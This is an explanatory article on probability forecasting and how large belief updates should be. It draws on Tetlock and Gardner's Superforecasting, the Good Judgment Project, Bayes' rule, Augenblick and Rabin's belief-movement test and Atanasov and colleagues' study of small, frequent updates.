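# Small, frequent updates in forecasting: avoiding underreaction and overreaction to evidence

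## What does the advice say, and which two errors does it warn against?

A probability forecast is a number that a person attaches to a claim about the future, such as a 75% chance that the United Nations refugee agency will report more than 250,000 registered Syrian refugees before 1 April 2013. A forecaster who changes this number in response to news is updating the forecast. She underreacts if she changes it less than the evidence warrants and overreacts if she changes it more. The best-known advice on avoiding both errors comes from *Superforecasting* (2015), by the political scientist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. They recommend constant attention to the evidence and report that the best forecasters mostly change their numbers a little at a time.

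### Keeping score

Tetlock and Gardner could identify the best forecasters because they had scores for thousands of people. They used the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the truth. For questions with two possible answers, *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) uses the version 2 × (1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to the correct answer. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 2, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5 whatever the outcome.

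If the event happens, a forecast of 60% scores 2 × 0.4² = 0.32 and a forecast of 90% scores 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.72 and 1.62 respectively. Someone who thinks the chance is 60% can therefore expect a score of 0.48 from forecasting 60% and a worse score of 0.66 from forecasting 90%, which leaves no reason to exaggerate.

The tournament behind the book applied this rule each day and averaged the daily scores for each question. A forecast stood until the forecaster replaced it. On a 100-day question that resolves yes, a forecaster who stays at 60% scores 0.32, while one who moves from 60% to 90% at the halfway mark scores 0.17. An early update in the right direction improves the score more than a late one, and a mistaken update worsens it for each day it stands.

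### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored the tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of online volunteers and asked them to forecast geopolitical events months to a year ahead. Each of the four seasons had more than 100 questions. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree, or to be close to earning one, and took a set of psychological tests. Those who answered at least 25 questions received a gift certificate worth $150 or $250, with no bonus for accuracy. According to a passage of the book quoted in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Superforecasting"*, the project beat the official control group by 60% in its first year and by 78%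 in its second, and IARPA then dropped the other teams.

At the end of each season, the project named its most accurate 2% superforecasters and invited them to work together in small teams. Luck does not explain their results. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that about 70% kept the title from one year to the next, and that the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65 across all forecasters. The best superforecaster in the second year, Doug Lorch, scored 0.14, where lower is better. AI Impacts' accompanying blog post says that giving even odds on every answer would have scored 0.53 on the same questions. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Superforecasting* notes, however, that any group has a top 2%, and that nothing in the data suggests superforecasters are a separate kind of person.

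Superforecasters also updated much more often than other people did. But according to the chapter summaries in *Superforecasting Notes*, their first forecasts were already at least 50% more accurate than those of regular forecasters, so they would have come out ahead even if no one had been allowed to update.

### The fourth commandment

The advice comes from *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*, the appendix to Tetlock and Gardner's 2015 book. The fourth commandment is to "strike the right balance between under- and overreacting to evidence", and most of its text is about keeping forecasts up to date. Tetlock and Gardner compare updating to brushing and flossing, which are boring and occasionally uncomfortable but worth the trouble in the long run.

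Updating can also be hard, because the forecaster has to pick faint signals out of noisy news without being swayed by hopes about the outcome. Good forecasters work out what would have to happen before the event could, then look for signs of it, some of which may be false. Tetlock and Gardner give the example of an article critical of North Korea in the official Chinese press, which could mean that Beijing is about to put pressure on Pyongyang or just that an editor made an odd decision.

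They then discuss how large the updates should be. The best forecasters "tend to be incremental belief updaters", they write, often going from 0.4 to 0.35 or from 0.6 to 0.65. Words like "might" and "maybe" are too coarse to express such differences, which they think separate good forecasters from great ones over time. But superforecasters "also know how to jump". They move fast when a signal is diagnostic, meaning that it would be much more likely to appear if the event were coming than if it were not. Good Judgment, the forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded, has a shortened version of the commandments on its website that keeps the comparison to dental hygiene but leaves out both the small steps and the jumps. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, includes both in its summary, with many small updates as the usual pattern and a big one occasionally.

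The sentence about small updates describes what good forecasters tend to do. It is not an instruction to make smaller updates, and a reader who treats it as one may go wrong, because a forecaster whose first estimate is nearly right needs only small updates anyway. Atanasov and colleagues later confirmed that small updates and accuracy go together, but this doesn't show which causes the other.

The Brier score gives a rough measure of how much each half of the advice matters. On average, an inaccurate forecast adds a penalty to the forecaster's score equal to twice the square of the gap between her probability and the right one. If she stays at 60%, the daily penalty is 0.005 when the right number is 65% and 0.18, thirty-six times as much, when it is 90%. Small corrections therefore have to be frequent to make much difference, and missing one large change can cancel the gains from many of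 them.

### Underreaction: beliefs that outlive their evidence

Underreaction is hard to detect because in everyday life nobody can say exactly how far a belief should have moved, only that it should have moved somewhat. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, point to one case where the standard is clear. If all the evidence behind a belief turns out to be fictitious, the belief should return to where it was before. When it doesn't, psychologists call this belief perseverance.

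Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments to test this idea. Of the 204 participants, all of them female, 144 were undergraduates and 60 were still at high school. The participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity. The experimenters told each participant that she had done well or badly, then explained thoroughly that they had assigned these verdicts at random beforehand. The participants understood and accepted the explanation, but those who had been told they succeeded still rated their ability higher, and expected better results in future, than those who had been told they failed. In the second experiment, observers who had watched both the feedback and the explanation kept the same false impressions. A longer debriefing, in which the experimenters discussed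 the tendency of such beliefs to persist, generally corrected the participants' mistaken views of themselves.

Anderson and colleagues measured the effect with a different task. They gave Stanford undergraduates two invented case histories, one of a successful firefighter and one of an unsuccessful one. For half of the students the successful man took risks, and for the other half he was cautious. The students wrote a page explaining the pattern, and the experimenters then told two thirds of them that the evidence was made up. Everyone then estimated how much more often good firefighters choose the risky option than bad ones do. Among students who had not been told, the two versions of the story produced average answers 66 percentage points apart (51.8 against −14.2). Among those who had, the answers were still 37 points apart (36.0 against −1.3), where a full correction would have brought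 the gap to zero. The debriefing therefore removed about 43% of the gap on this measure, and it removed about 30% on two others. Anderson and colleagues call its impact "minimal", which seems a little strong for reductions of that size in groups of ten and twenty students. Even so, the students clearly underreacted to learning that the evidence was made up.

Their explanation is that people invent a cause for what they have learned, and the cause still sounds plausible after the facts are discredited. Writing down their reasons helps forecasters check them later, but a written explanation of why a government will fall can still seem convincing after the poll that prompted it turns out to be wrong.

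Outside the laboratory, commitment to a belief makes underreaction worse. Tetlock and Gardner's historical example is the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. The officials responsible expected sabotage, and when years passed without any, they still would not admit a mistake. People this committed may even treat the absence of an event as a sign that it is coming, according to Biopolitics and Bionews's (2016) page-by-page notes on Tetlock and Gardner's book. Public commitment hardens a belief, and Tetlock and Gardner suspect that superforecasters benefit from being amateurs whose reputations depend little on any one question.

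The refugee question at the start of this section comes from the tournament. In *Implicit in a 75% probability of X is a 25% probability of not-X*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, a participant complained that some people had put the chance at 75% when the agency had already registered 242,000 refugees and was adding 1,000 to 2,000 a day. At that rate the count would pass 250,000 in about a week. The forecast was almost certainly too low, but we can't tell from one number whether a forecaster started badly or started sensibly and then stopped paying attention.

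### Overreaction: facts that should not have counted

For the opposite error, Tetlock and Gardner discuss the dilution effect. Atanasov and colleagues, citing Tetlock and Boettger (1989), describe it as a tendency to discount valid cues as uninformative ones accumulate. In the refugee question, a forecaster who knows the current count and the daily increase has nearly everything she needs, and might say 97%. Suppose she then reads a profile of the agency's spokesman and a long article about the history of the camps. Neither bears on whether the count will rise by another 8,000. If she lowers her forecast to 85% because the picture now feels more complicated, she has let irrelevant facts dilute the relevant ones.

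Atanasov and colleagues class this as overreaction. The movement is an overreaction to the irrelevant material, but it is also an underreaction to the count. A person can therefore make both errors in a single update, and making all her updates larger or smaller will not help if she cannot tell which facts matter.

Stock traders overreact in a more familiar way when they see meaning in a day's price movements, trade on it, and end up with less than investors who buy and hold. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that such people focus on striking details of the case and neglect the base rate, which is how often things of that sort happen in general. Other research points to underreaction. The psychologist Ward Edwards argued in 1968 that people typically revise in the right direction but not far enough. US intelligence training stresses the danger of underreaction, which could push analysts towards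 overreaction. A forecaster can't learn from the laboratory literature which error she is more prone to.

### Where does the balance lie?

A LessWrong member posted the text of the commandments on the site, and one reader called the appendix "exceedingly useless", objecting that most of it is advice to find the right balance between two extremes, without enough context to work out where that balance is. The member who posted it replied that the book devotes a chapter to each commandment, but conceded that the book had not improved their own calibration much.

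This is a fair complaint about the wording of the fourth commandment. Suppose two forecasters at 60% hear the same news, and one moves to 65% while the other moves to 90%. Both can cite the commandment, since it has one sentence about small steps and another about jumping. The right update depends on how diagnostic the news was, and the commandment gives no way to work that out. The body of the book does offer a standard, in a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, which is to update "in proportion to the weight of the evidence". Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate that update, although Tim Minto, whom Tetlock and Gardner present as a top superforecaster, made hundreds of updated forecasts without using the formula once.

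Tetlock and Gardner's answer is in the last two of their eleven commandments. In the tenth, they compare forecasting to riding a bicycle, which people learn not from a physics textbook but by practicing, with clear feedback about whether they are staying up or crashing. The eleventh is not to treat the commandments as binding rules, which are impossible because no two cases are exactly alike.

There is some evidence that written guidance helps. The project gave some of its volunteers a tutorial on concepts that the appendix summarises. The tutorial took about an hour to read and improved their accuracy by roughly 10% over a whole tournament year. However, it also covered skills other than updating, such as starting from comparable past cases, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the advice in the fourth commandment.

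Practice helps much less without measurement. Police officers get plenty of practice at spotting liars but seldom learn for certain who was lying, and in tests their confidence grows with experience while their skill barely improves. Forecasters also need a record of their forecasts, because they can misremember them. In 1988 Tetlock asked experts how likely the Soviet Communist Party was to lose its monopoly on power within five years. When he asked them in 1992 and 1993 to recall their answers, their figures were on average 31 percentage points too high, and one who had said 20% remembered 70%. Relying on those memories would have taught the experts very little about how well they had updated.

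The reply in the tenth commandment works only for someone who writes down numerical forecasts on questions that will clearly resolve, and then scores them. Even with a running Brier score, a bad result can come from a poor first forecast as easily as from updates that were too large or too small. To separate the two, a forecaster has to record every forecast with its date, then calculate what the score would have been if each update had been larger or smaller, as Atanasov and colleagues did with the tournament's forecasts.

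## How large should an update be?

When two forecasters at 60% hear the same news and one moves to 65% while the other moves to 90%, they disagree about the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the news is if the event will happen than if it won't. Bayes' rule uses this ratio to calculate how far to revise a probability.

### Bayes' rule in odds

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a probability of 60% gives odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. When news arrives, the forecaster multiplies her old odds by the likelihood ratio to get her new odds. To turn odds back into a probability, she divides the odds by one plus the odds.

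Suppose two forecasters start at 60%, or odds of 1.5, and the same news moves the first to 65% and the second to 90%. The first forecaster's odds rose to about 1.86, so they treated the news as 1.24 times as probable if the event was coming as if it wasn't. The second forecaster's odds rose to 9, so they treated it as 6 times as probable. A likelihood ratio of 10 would have justified odds of 15, or about 94%.

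Forecasters rarely know the ratio exactly, but they can estimate it by asking how likely the news would be if the event were coming and if it were not. Tetlock and Gardner give the example of an article critical of North Korea in the official Chinese press. Suppose the chance of such an article in a given month is 30% if Beijing is about to put pressure on Pyongyang and 20% if it is not. The ratio is 1.5, which raises a 20% forecast of pressure to about 27%. Someone who considers only how well the article fits with coming pressure ignores the chance that it would have appeared anyway, and will probably raise the forecast too much.

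The likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so many small updates can add up to a large one. Ten independent pieces with a ratio of 1.24 each have a combined ratio of about 8.6, which moves a forecast from 60% to about 93%, almost as far as a single piece with a ratio of 10 would. Ten articles about the same poll are not independent, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

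The steps from 60% to 93% shrink from 5 points for the first piece of evidence to less than 2 for the tenth, although every piece is equally strong. The size of an update in percentage points is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence behind it. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) give an example from basketball, where a basket that raises a team's chances of winning from 50% to 60% is about as informative as one that raises them from 90% to 93%.

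### Why the expected change is zero

A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance is waiting for a report. She thinks the report has an 80% chance of being favourable if the event is going to happen and a 40% chance if it isn't, so the overall chance of a favourable report is 64%. By Bayes' rule, a favourable report would raise her forecast to 75% and an unfavourable one would lower it to about 33%. Her forecast will probably rise, but the less likely fall would be larger, and the average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 60%.

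This is true of any evidence she might receive. If she expected her forecast to be 65% on average after the report, she would already have grounds for saying 65%. Eliezer Yudkowsky's rule in *Update Yourself Incrementally* is that the weighted mean of the probabilities she might hold later must equal the one she holds now. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

The rule also limits how likely a large change can be. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. For example, someone who gives a 1% probability to AI causing a catastrophe for humanity should think it at most 10% likely that their probability will ever reach 10%. If the chance were higher, the average of their possible future probabilities would exceed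 1%, even if all the others were 0%.

### How much movement to expect in total

A forecaster can predict the total size of her updates, though not their average direction, if she measures size as the sum of the squared changes in her probability. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) call this sum "movement" in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They measure the uncertainty of a probability p as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

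Let p be today's forecast and q tomorrow's, and let E stand for the average over everything the forecaster might learn in between. Two short calculations give the result:

- Expected movement is E[(q − p)²]. Because q is equal to p on average, this simplifies to E[q²] − p².
- The expected fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)]. Again because q is equal to p on average, this also simplifies to E[q²] − p².

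Expected movement therefore equals the expected reduction in uncertainty at every step, whatever kind of evidence arrives, and so do their totals over all the steps. By the time the forecaster knows the answer, her uncertainty has fallen from p(1 − p) to zero, so she should expect a total movement of p(1 − p) between now and then.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with an observer who forecasts whether two fair coins, tossed in turn, will both land heads. She starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 0.25² = 1/16. If it lands heads, she rises to 50%, then moves to 100% or 0% after the second toss, for a movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected movement is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75. If she saw both coins at once, she would jump to 100% a quarter of the time (a movement of 9/16) and fall to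 0% otherwise (1/16), and the expected movement would still be 3/16.

This helps explain why a good first forecast goes with small updates. Someone who starts at 50% should expect a total movement of 0.25, while someone who justifiably starts at 90% should expect only 0.09. The second forecaster can make smaller updates without underreacting to the evidence.

Forecasters can also use the identity to check for errors without knowing what the right forecast was. People who overreact to news tend to show excess movement, meaning more than their fall in uncertainty justifies, and people who underreact tend to show too little. Augenblick and Rabin imagine Abigail, whose probability of a Republican win in the next presidential election goes from 35% to 54%, then to 78%, then back to 44%. Her movement so far is about 0.21, nearly all of the 0.23 she should have expected for the whole question, yet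 she is slightly less certain than when she began.

That looks suspicious but proves little, since a rational forecaster can meet a run of contradictory news. Augenblick and Rabin prove only that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.07, about eight times the expected amount. The test therefore needs many questions. When they applied it to forecasters in the Good Judgment Project's tournament, they found 20% more movement than expected, on average. The test can't detect mistakes in a move that starts from exactly 50%, and it doesn't work for forecasts of a date, which have no fixed scale like 0% to 100%.

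### Does the rule require frequent small updates?

The AI researcher Thomas Kwa used similar mathematics in a LessWrong post, *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*. Kwa imagines a probability of doom that starts at 50% and moves up or down by one point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%. This takes about 2,500 steps on average. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that means a one-point update four or five times a week. Kwa expects fewer in practice, because some evidence will come in large pieces, but still thinks an ideal market price would move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks.

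A commenter named Lawrence explained in a reply where the number comes from. The expected total movement from 50% is 0.25, and each one-point step contributes 0.01² = 0.0001, so a forecaster should expect 0.25/0.0001 = 2,500 steps. Because the steps are squared, the expected number falls quickly as they get larger, to 100 for five-point steps (0.0025 each) and 25 for ten-point steps (0.01 each). A single jump from 50% to 90% contributes as much movement as 1,600 one-point steps.

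Lawrence also describes a case in which small weekly updates would be wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives doom a 50% chance of arriving in the next ten years, thinks it is equally likely to come at any time in that period, and expects no advance warning. In a typical week she learns only that it hasn't happened yet, so her forecast should fall by about a tenth of a point. Over the whole decade, she should expect a 50% chance of making one update of more than one point, because only doom itself would cause one.

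Another commenter objected that the choice of one-point steps was arbitrary, and mathematically, this is right. The identity fixes the expected total movement but not the size of the steps, so a few large jumps can be as rational as thousands of small moves. Kwa's conclusion depends on the empirical claim that informative news about AI arrives most weeks. Kwa defends this claim by comparison with the stock market, where the S&P 500 often moves 1% in a week but moves 10% only a couple of times a decade. The comparison is reasonable for a subject with as much news as AI, but not for every question.

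Kwa and Lawrence later agreed that both kinds of model exist, and that people should not try to make a one-point update every week. Someone who did so for ten years would accumulate a movement of only about 0.05, a fifth of what she should expect starting from 50%, so most of her movement would have to come from larger updates.

The calculation is more useful as a rough check on a forecaster's own habits. One commenter had been changing their probability of doom by five points every one to three weeks. At that rate they would make between 170 and 520 such changes in ten years, compared with an expected 100, so they concluded that they were updating too much.

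### Forecasts that drift towards a deadline

Gregory Lewis argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that a steady move in one direction, such as from 25% to 20% to 15%, does not prove that the forecaster underreacted and should have gone straight to 15%. The martingale rule requires only that the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts equal today's forecast, so a likely small fall can balance an unlikely large rise.

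When a question asks if something will occur before a deadline and the risk is about the same each day, as with the death of a head of state, the forecast should fall as time passes without the event. Suppose the chance for the whole period is 25%. The chance that the event doesn't occur is then 75% for the whole period and the square root of 0.75, or about 87%, for half of it. If nothing has happened halfway through, the forecast should be about 13%, and with a quarter of the time left it should be about 7%.

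A forecaster who follows this path makes dozens of tiny updates, nearly all of them downwards, and every one is correct. She would have been wrong to start at 13%, because there was also a 13% chance that the event would happen in the first half and raise her forecast to 100%. Her half-time forecast, averaged over both possibilities, is 25%, as the rule requires.

Lewis thinks predictable drift is common even without a deadline. In January 2022, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president. Someone who agreed with them should have expected the next piece of news to favour Macron more often than not, because it would probably come from a world where he would win. Good news might then raise the forecast to 63%, while rarer bad news might lower it to 54%. Expecting news to favour the likelier outcome is a sensible default,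 but it can fail on deadline questions. If the daily risk is steady, a forecaster at 60% thinks the event will probably happen, but her next update will almost certainly be downwards.

Lewis recommends distinguishing sluggish updating from proper drift by checking calibration over many questions. Events given an 80% chance should happen about 80% of the time, whether the 80% was a first forecast or a much revised one. If first forecasts pass this test but later ones are increasingly underconfident, the forecaster is probably updating too slowly.

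Being ahead of the crowd is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. Lewis imagines ten questions on which the consensus is a well-calibrated 90%, and a forecaster who says 99% on all of them. Nine of the events happen, so the consensus moves towards her on nine of the ten questions. Her average Brier score is still worse than the consensus's (0.196 against 0.180, where lower is better), because she loses more on the one miss than she gains on the other nine.

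### Which evidence do people misjudge?

When psychologists control the evidence, they can measure underreaction and overreaction exactly. In the standard experiment, a person sees chips drawn from one of two bags and estimates the probability that they came from each bag. In Ward Edwards's best-known example, one bag has 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other has the reverse. After twelve draws with eight red chips and four blue, the probability of the mostly red bag is about 97%, but people typically answer between 70% and 80%. Edwards called this underreaction conservatism, and found that opinions usually change in proportion to the answer from Bayes' rule.

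Later experiments mostly agreed with Edwards. Augenblick and colleagues looked at 21 papers in which people drew inferences from evidence of this kind. In every paper that showed people a single draw, the draw pointed to the right answer at least 60% of the time. News about politics or technology is often weaker evidence, and those single-draw experiments didn't test how people respond to evidence that weak.

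They filled the gap with an online experiment on 500 people. A computer picked a green or a purple deck with equal probability, and the participant saw one card from it. One deck had more spades and the other had more diamonds, in mirrored proportions, so the card's suit was evidence about the deck. The experimenters used 16 strengths of evidence. The weakest should have raised a participant's probability for the more likely deck from 50% to just over 50%, and the strongest should have raised it to about 95%. Nearly everyone updated in the right direction, but they treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and the strongest as only about two thirds as strong as it was.

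A simple formula fits the results. Let S be the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. On average, people updated as if the strength of the evidence were 0.88 × S^0.76 instead of S. It gives these results for two cards:

- A card that should take a participant from 50% to 52% has a likelihood ratio of 1.083 and a strength of 0.080. The formula gives a perceived strength of 0.129, so she says about 53.2%.
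- A card that should take her to 90% has a ratio of 9 and a strength of 2.197. The perceived strength is 1.601, so she says about 83.2%.

The two errors meet at about 64%, or a likelihood ratio of 1.8. Below it people overreact on average, and above it they underreact.

Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people know which way the evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they shift their estimate of that strength towards a middling value. Consistent with this, people who did worse on a short reasoning test made larger errors, and errors shrank with practice. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with another 500 people, where the starting probability was a quarter or a third instead of a half.

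If the formula also holds for the forecasters at 60%, news that should take them to 65% would take them to about 66%, and news that should take them to 94% would take them to about 89%. The Brier penalty per day for the second error is roughly fifteen times as large as for the first. But weak news is far more common, and the errors it leads to can add up. Ten separate pieces that together should take a forecaster from 60% to 93% would take her to 96%, while a single piece of the same total strength would take her only to 88%. This assumes she reacts to each piece separately. When participants saw several cards at once, they reacted less than to one card of equal combined strength.

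The pattern also appeared outside card games. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chances after each made or missed shot in an imaginary game. The fans gave shots in the first quarter about 1.6 times the weight they deserved. In the fourth quarter, when a basket is much stronger evidence of who will win, they gave shots less than two thirds of the weight they deserved. Betting prices from about 260,000 sporting events moved too much early in games and too little towards the end. Prices of options on the S&P 500 moved too much until about ten days before the options expired, and too little after that. The market results support the experiments but don't replicate them, because market prices are not the beliefs of any one person.

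It is less clear how well the pattern describes people forecasting the future than people inferring which deck a card came from. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, report that inference experiments mostly find underreaction, while surveys of economic and financial forecasts mostly find overreaction, particularly at long horizons. Carnegie Mellon University describes an experiment that compared the two tasks using the same information, and Augenblick and colleagues cite it as evidence of overreaction in forecasting. In a model from *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, people who neglect a single feature of the evidence overreact when the evidence is weak and underreact when it is strong, but neglecting several features at once can break the pattern. Forecasters can neglect many features of real news, including the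 reliability of the source and the time left on the question, so the switch from overreaction to underreaction may come well above or below 64%.

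## Do accurate forecasters update often and in small steps?

Atanasov and colleagues measured the updating habits of forecasters in the Good Judgment Project and checked which habits went with good scores. They could not check each update against Bayes' rule because real political events have no known correct probability. The most accurate forecasters made small, frequent updates. But small steps were mainly a sign of a good first forecast, and making everyone's updates smaller in a simulation made their scores worse.

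### Measuring the habits

The study covers 515 volunteers and 481 questions from the tournament's four seasons. The median question stayed open for 81 days. The volunteers worked alone, without seeing anyone else's forecasts, and each had updated on at least ten questions. On average they attempted 113 questions and updated on 43.

Atanasov and colleagues explain their three measures using the question of whether Bashar al-Assad would cease to be president of Syria by 1 May 2020. A forecaster starts at 25%, later enters 25% again, then moves to 45% and finally to 9%.

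- Her update frequency is 3, because she made three different forecasts (25%, 45% and 9%).
- Her update magnitude is 28 percentage points, the average of a 20-point rise and a 36-point fall.
- Her confirmation rate is 25%, because one of her four entries repeated the one before it.

Easy questions might produce both small updates and good scores, so the researchers randomly divided each forecaster's questions into two halves, measured updating habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated the split 50 times. Because forecasters chose which questions to answer, the researchers also compared each one only with others on the same question.

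The habits were very stable. The correlation between a person's update frequency on one half of the questions and on the other half was 0.98. It was 0.83 for confirmation and 0.79 for magnitude, and all three were higher than the 0.75 for accuracy. An employer can also observe these habits before any question resolves, so Atanasov and colleagues recommend using them to judge forecasters who don't have a track record yet.

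### What the accurate forecasters did

The average volunteer made only 2.0 forecasts per question, a first forecast and one update, and the average update was 20 points. "Frequent" therefore means something modest here. Atanasov and colleagues divided the forecasters at the medians, which were 1.6 forecasts per question and 19 points per update, and got these results:

| Updating habit | Forecasters | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
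|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large, frequent | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, infrequent | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large, infrequent | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

Calibration error measures how far people's probabilities were from how often the events happened. Discrimination measures how well they separated events that happened from events that didn't. The Brier score, where lower is better, rises with calibration error and falls with discrimination. About 0.12 of the 0.14 gap between the best and worst groups comes from discrimination. The small, frequent updaters were a little better calibrated and much better at telling which events would happen.

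Updating often and updating in small steps mattered about equally when Atanasov and colleagues held the other measures constant. They estimate that an untrained forecaster with average habits would score 0.36. Making 2.8 forecasts per question would improve that score to 0.33, while making 1.1 would worsen it to 0.39. Reducing the average update from 20 points to 10 would also give 0.33, and increasing it to 31 would give 0.39.

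Superforecasters updated even more often and in even smaller steps, with 5.1 forecasts per question and an average update of 11 points. On a question of median length, that is roughly one update every three weeks. These figures date from after they became superforecasters, when all of them had training and worked in teams, so their teammates may explain some of the difference from the solo volunteers.

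Forecasters who more often confirmed a forecast by re-entering the same number were slightly less accurate. The estimated score was 0.35 for people who almost never did this and 0.37 for people who did it in 37% of their entries. This is odd, because it is often correct to check the news and leave a forecast unchanged. Frequent confirming also doesn't seem to be an extreme form of caution, since the people who did it made updates of about the usual size. The association was no longer significant once Atanasov and colleagues controlled for intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness, so it is weak evidence against re-entering a number that still seems right.

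### Good starts and later improvement

Forecasters who updated in small steps had an advantage mainly in their first forecasts, while frequent updaters had one in their last. Atanasov and colleagues scored each person's first and last forecasts on a question separately. Forecasters whose steps were one standard deviation smaller than average had first forecasts that were 0.12 standard deviations better, but last forecasts only 0.04 better. Those who updated one standard deviation more often than average had first forecasts no better than anyone else's, but last forecasts 0.18 better.

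Forecasters who updated often logged in more, clicked on more news links, knew more about politics and scored higher on open-mindedness. Those who made small updates did better on tests of abstract reasoning but did not click on more news links than others. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that how often people update reflects how much information they process, while the size of their updates reflects how well they process it.

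The mathematics of movement would predict the link between small steps and good first forecasts. When Atanasov and colleagues also accounted for forecasters' accuracy on the other half of the questions, the association between update size and accuracy fell by about three quarters, and the association between update frequency and accuracy fell by about half. Larger steps still predicted slightly worse scores.

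### Why making smaller updates would not help

If small steps caused accuracy, people would have scored better with smaller updates. Atanasov and colleagues tested this by shrinking or enlarging each of everyone's updates by up to 30%, recalculating the forecasts, and scoring the last one. In the Assad example, shrinking the updates by 30% turns forecasts of 25%, 45% and 9% into 25%, 39% and 13.8%. Enlarging them by 30% gives 25%, 51% and 4.2%. Assad was still president on 1 May 2020, so the larger updates would have scored better on this question.

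About 65% of forecasters would have scored better with larger updates and 25% with smaller ones, while the remaining 10% did best with the updates they made. Enlarging all updates by 20% to 30% improved the average Brier score by 0.3%, and shrinking them made it up to 4% worse. Even forecasters who moved in small steps would have gained from larger ones, by 0.7% on average.

These gains are much smaller than the differences between forecasters. Last forecasts by small-step updaters scored 0.22 on average, against 0.29 for large-step updaters. An organisation can therefore use step size to choose forecasters, but it can't improve its existing forecasters by telling them to take smaller steps. For example, someone who starts at 50% and moves only to 55% after news that justifies 80% is taking steps as small as a superforecaster's, but without starting from as good a forecast.

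Small changes can be a bad sign when people make them for reasons other than new evidence. Atanasov and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Fildes and colleagues of experts who adjusted their companies' statistical forecasts. Large adjustments improved the forecasts, but small ones made them worse. The experts may have made the small changes to show that they were paying attention.

### What the training changed

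The project's training offers a better test of cause and effect, because the researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to it. The course contained no general advice to make small updates, yet trained forecasters made updates that were 12% smaller than those of untrained forecasters. Trained forecasters also updated 15% more often, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.075).

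Atanasov and colleagues then estimated how much of the training's effect on accuracy came through smaller updates and how much through more frequent ones. Smaller updates accounted for 29% of the effect (95% confidence interval: 9% to 55%). More frequent updates accounted for 17% (95% confidence interval: −2% to 35%), so their true share could be zero.

The researchers conclude that the training made people's updates smaller and that this improved their accuracy. Random assignment supports the first claim but not the second, because they randomised who received the training, not the size of anyone's updates. If the training improved people's first forecasts, those forecasts would have led to both better scores and smaller updates. Some of the improvement attributed to smaller updates would then have come from the better first forecasts.

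The researchers favor a similar explanation, that people who anchor a forecast in historical rates, as the course taught, may give less weight to the latest news. They compare two models that FiveThirtyEight published for the 2016 US presidential election. Forecasts from the model that combined polls with stable information, such as economic indicators, moved less than forecasts from the model that used only polls. The researchers found less support for the idea that training led people to pick up more of the faint signals, because small-step updaters did not read noticeably more news.

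### Did forecasters move too little or too much?

The simulation suggests that forecasters underreacted slightly, but the test for excess movement suggests that they moved their forecasts too much. In the appendix to their paper, Atanasov and colleagues report an average excess of 0.074 per question for large-step updaters and 0.006, barely distinguishable from zero, for small-step updaters. Frequent updaters had less excess movement (0.024) than infrequent ones (0.044).

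Augenblick and Rabin found the 20% excess movement in a larger sample of the tournament's forecasters, 3,408 people forecasting 291 events. About 64% of the forecasters showed some excess movement, and the tendency was a lasting trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

Both results can be right, though the explanation below is an inference and not a finding of either paper. When the simulation scales every update by the same percentage, a person's simulated last forecast depends only on her actual first and last forecasts, because the swings in between cancel out. The Assad forecaster went from 25% to 45% and then to 9%. Had she gone straight from 25% to 9%, her result in the simulation would have been the same at every step size, but her total movement by the time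 the question resolved would have been 0.03 instead of 0.18. The simulation therefore shows that people ended slightly too close to where they started, and the movement test shows that they moved back and forth too much along the way.

The movement test also counts noise as movement. If a forecaster's numbers are off by a random 5 points or so each time, because she rounds or is in a different mood, this adds about 0.005 to the movement of each update. That is more than a third of the average excess that Augenblick and Rabin found, but noise is unlikely to explain all of it. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the random error would need a standard deviation of 13 points for forecasts near 50% to explain the full excess, which they consider implausibly high.

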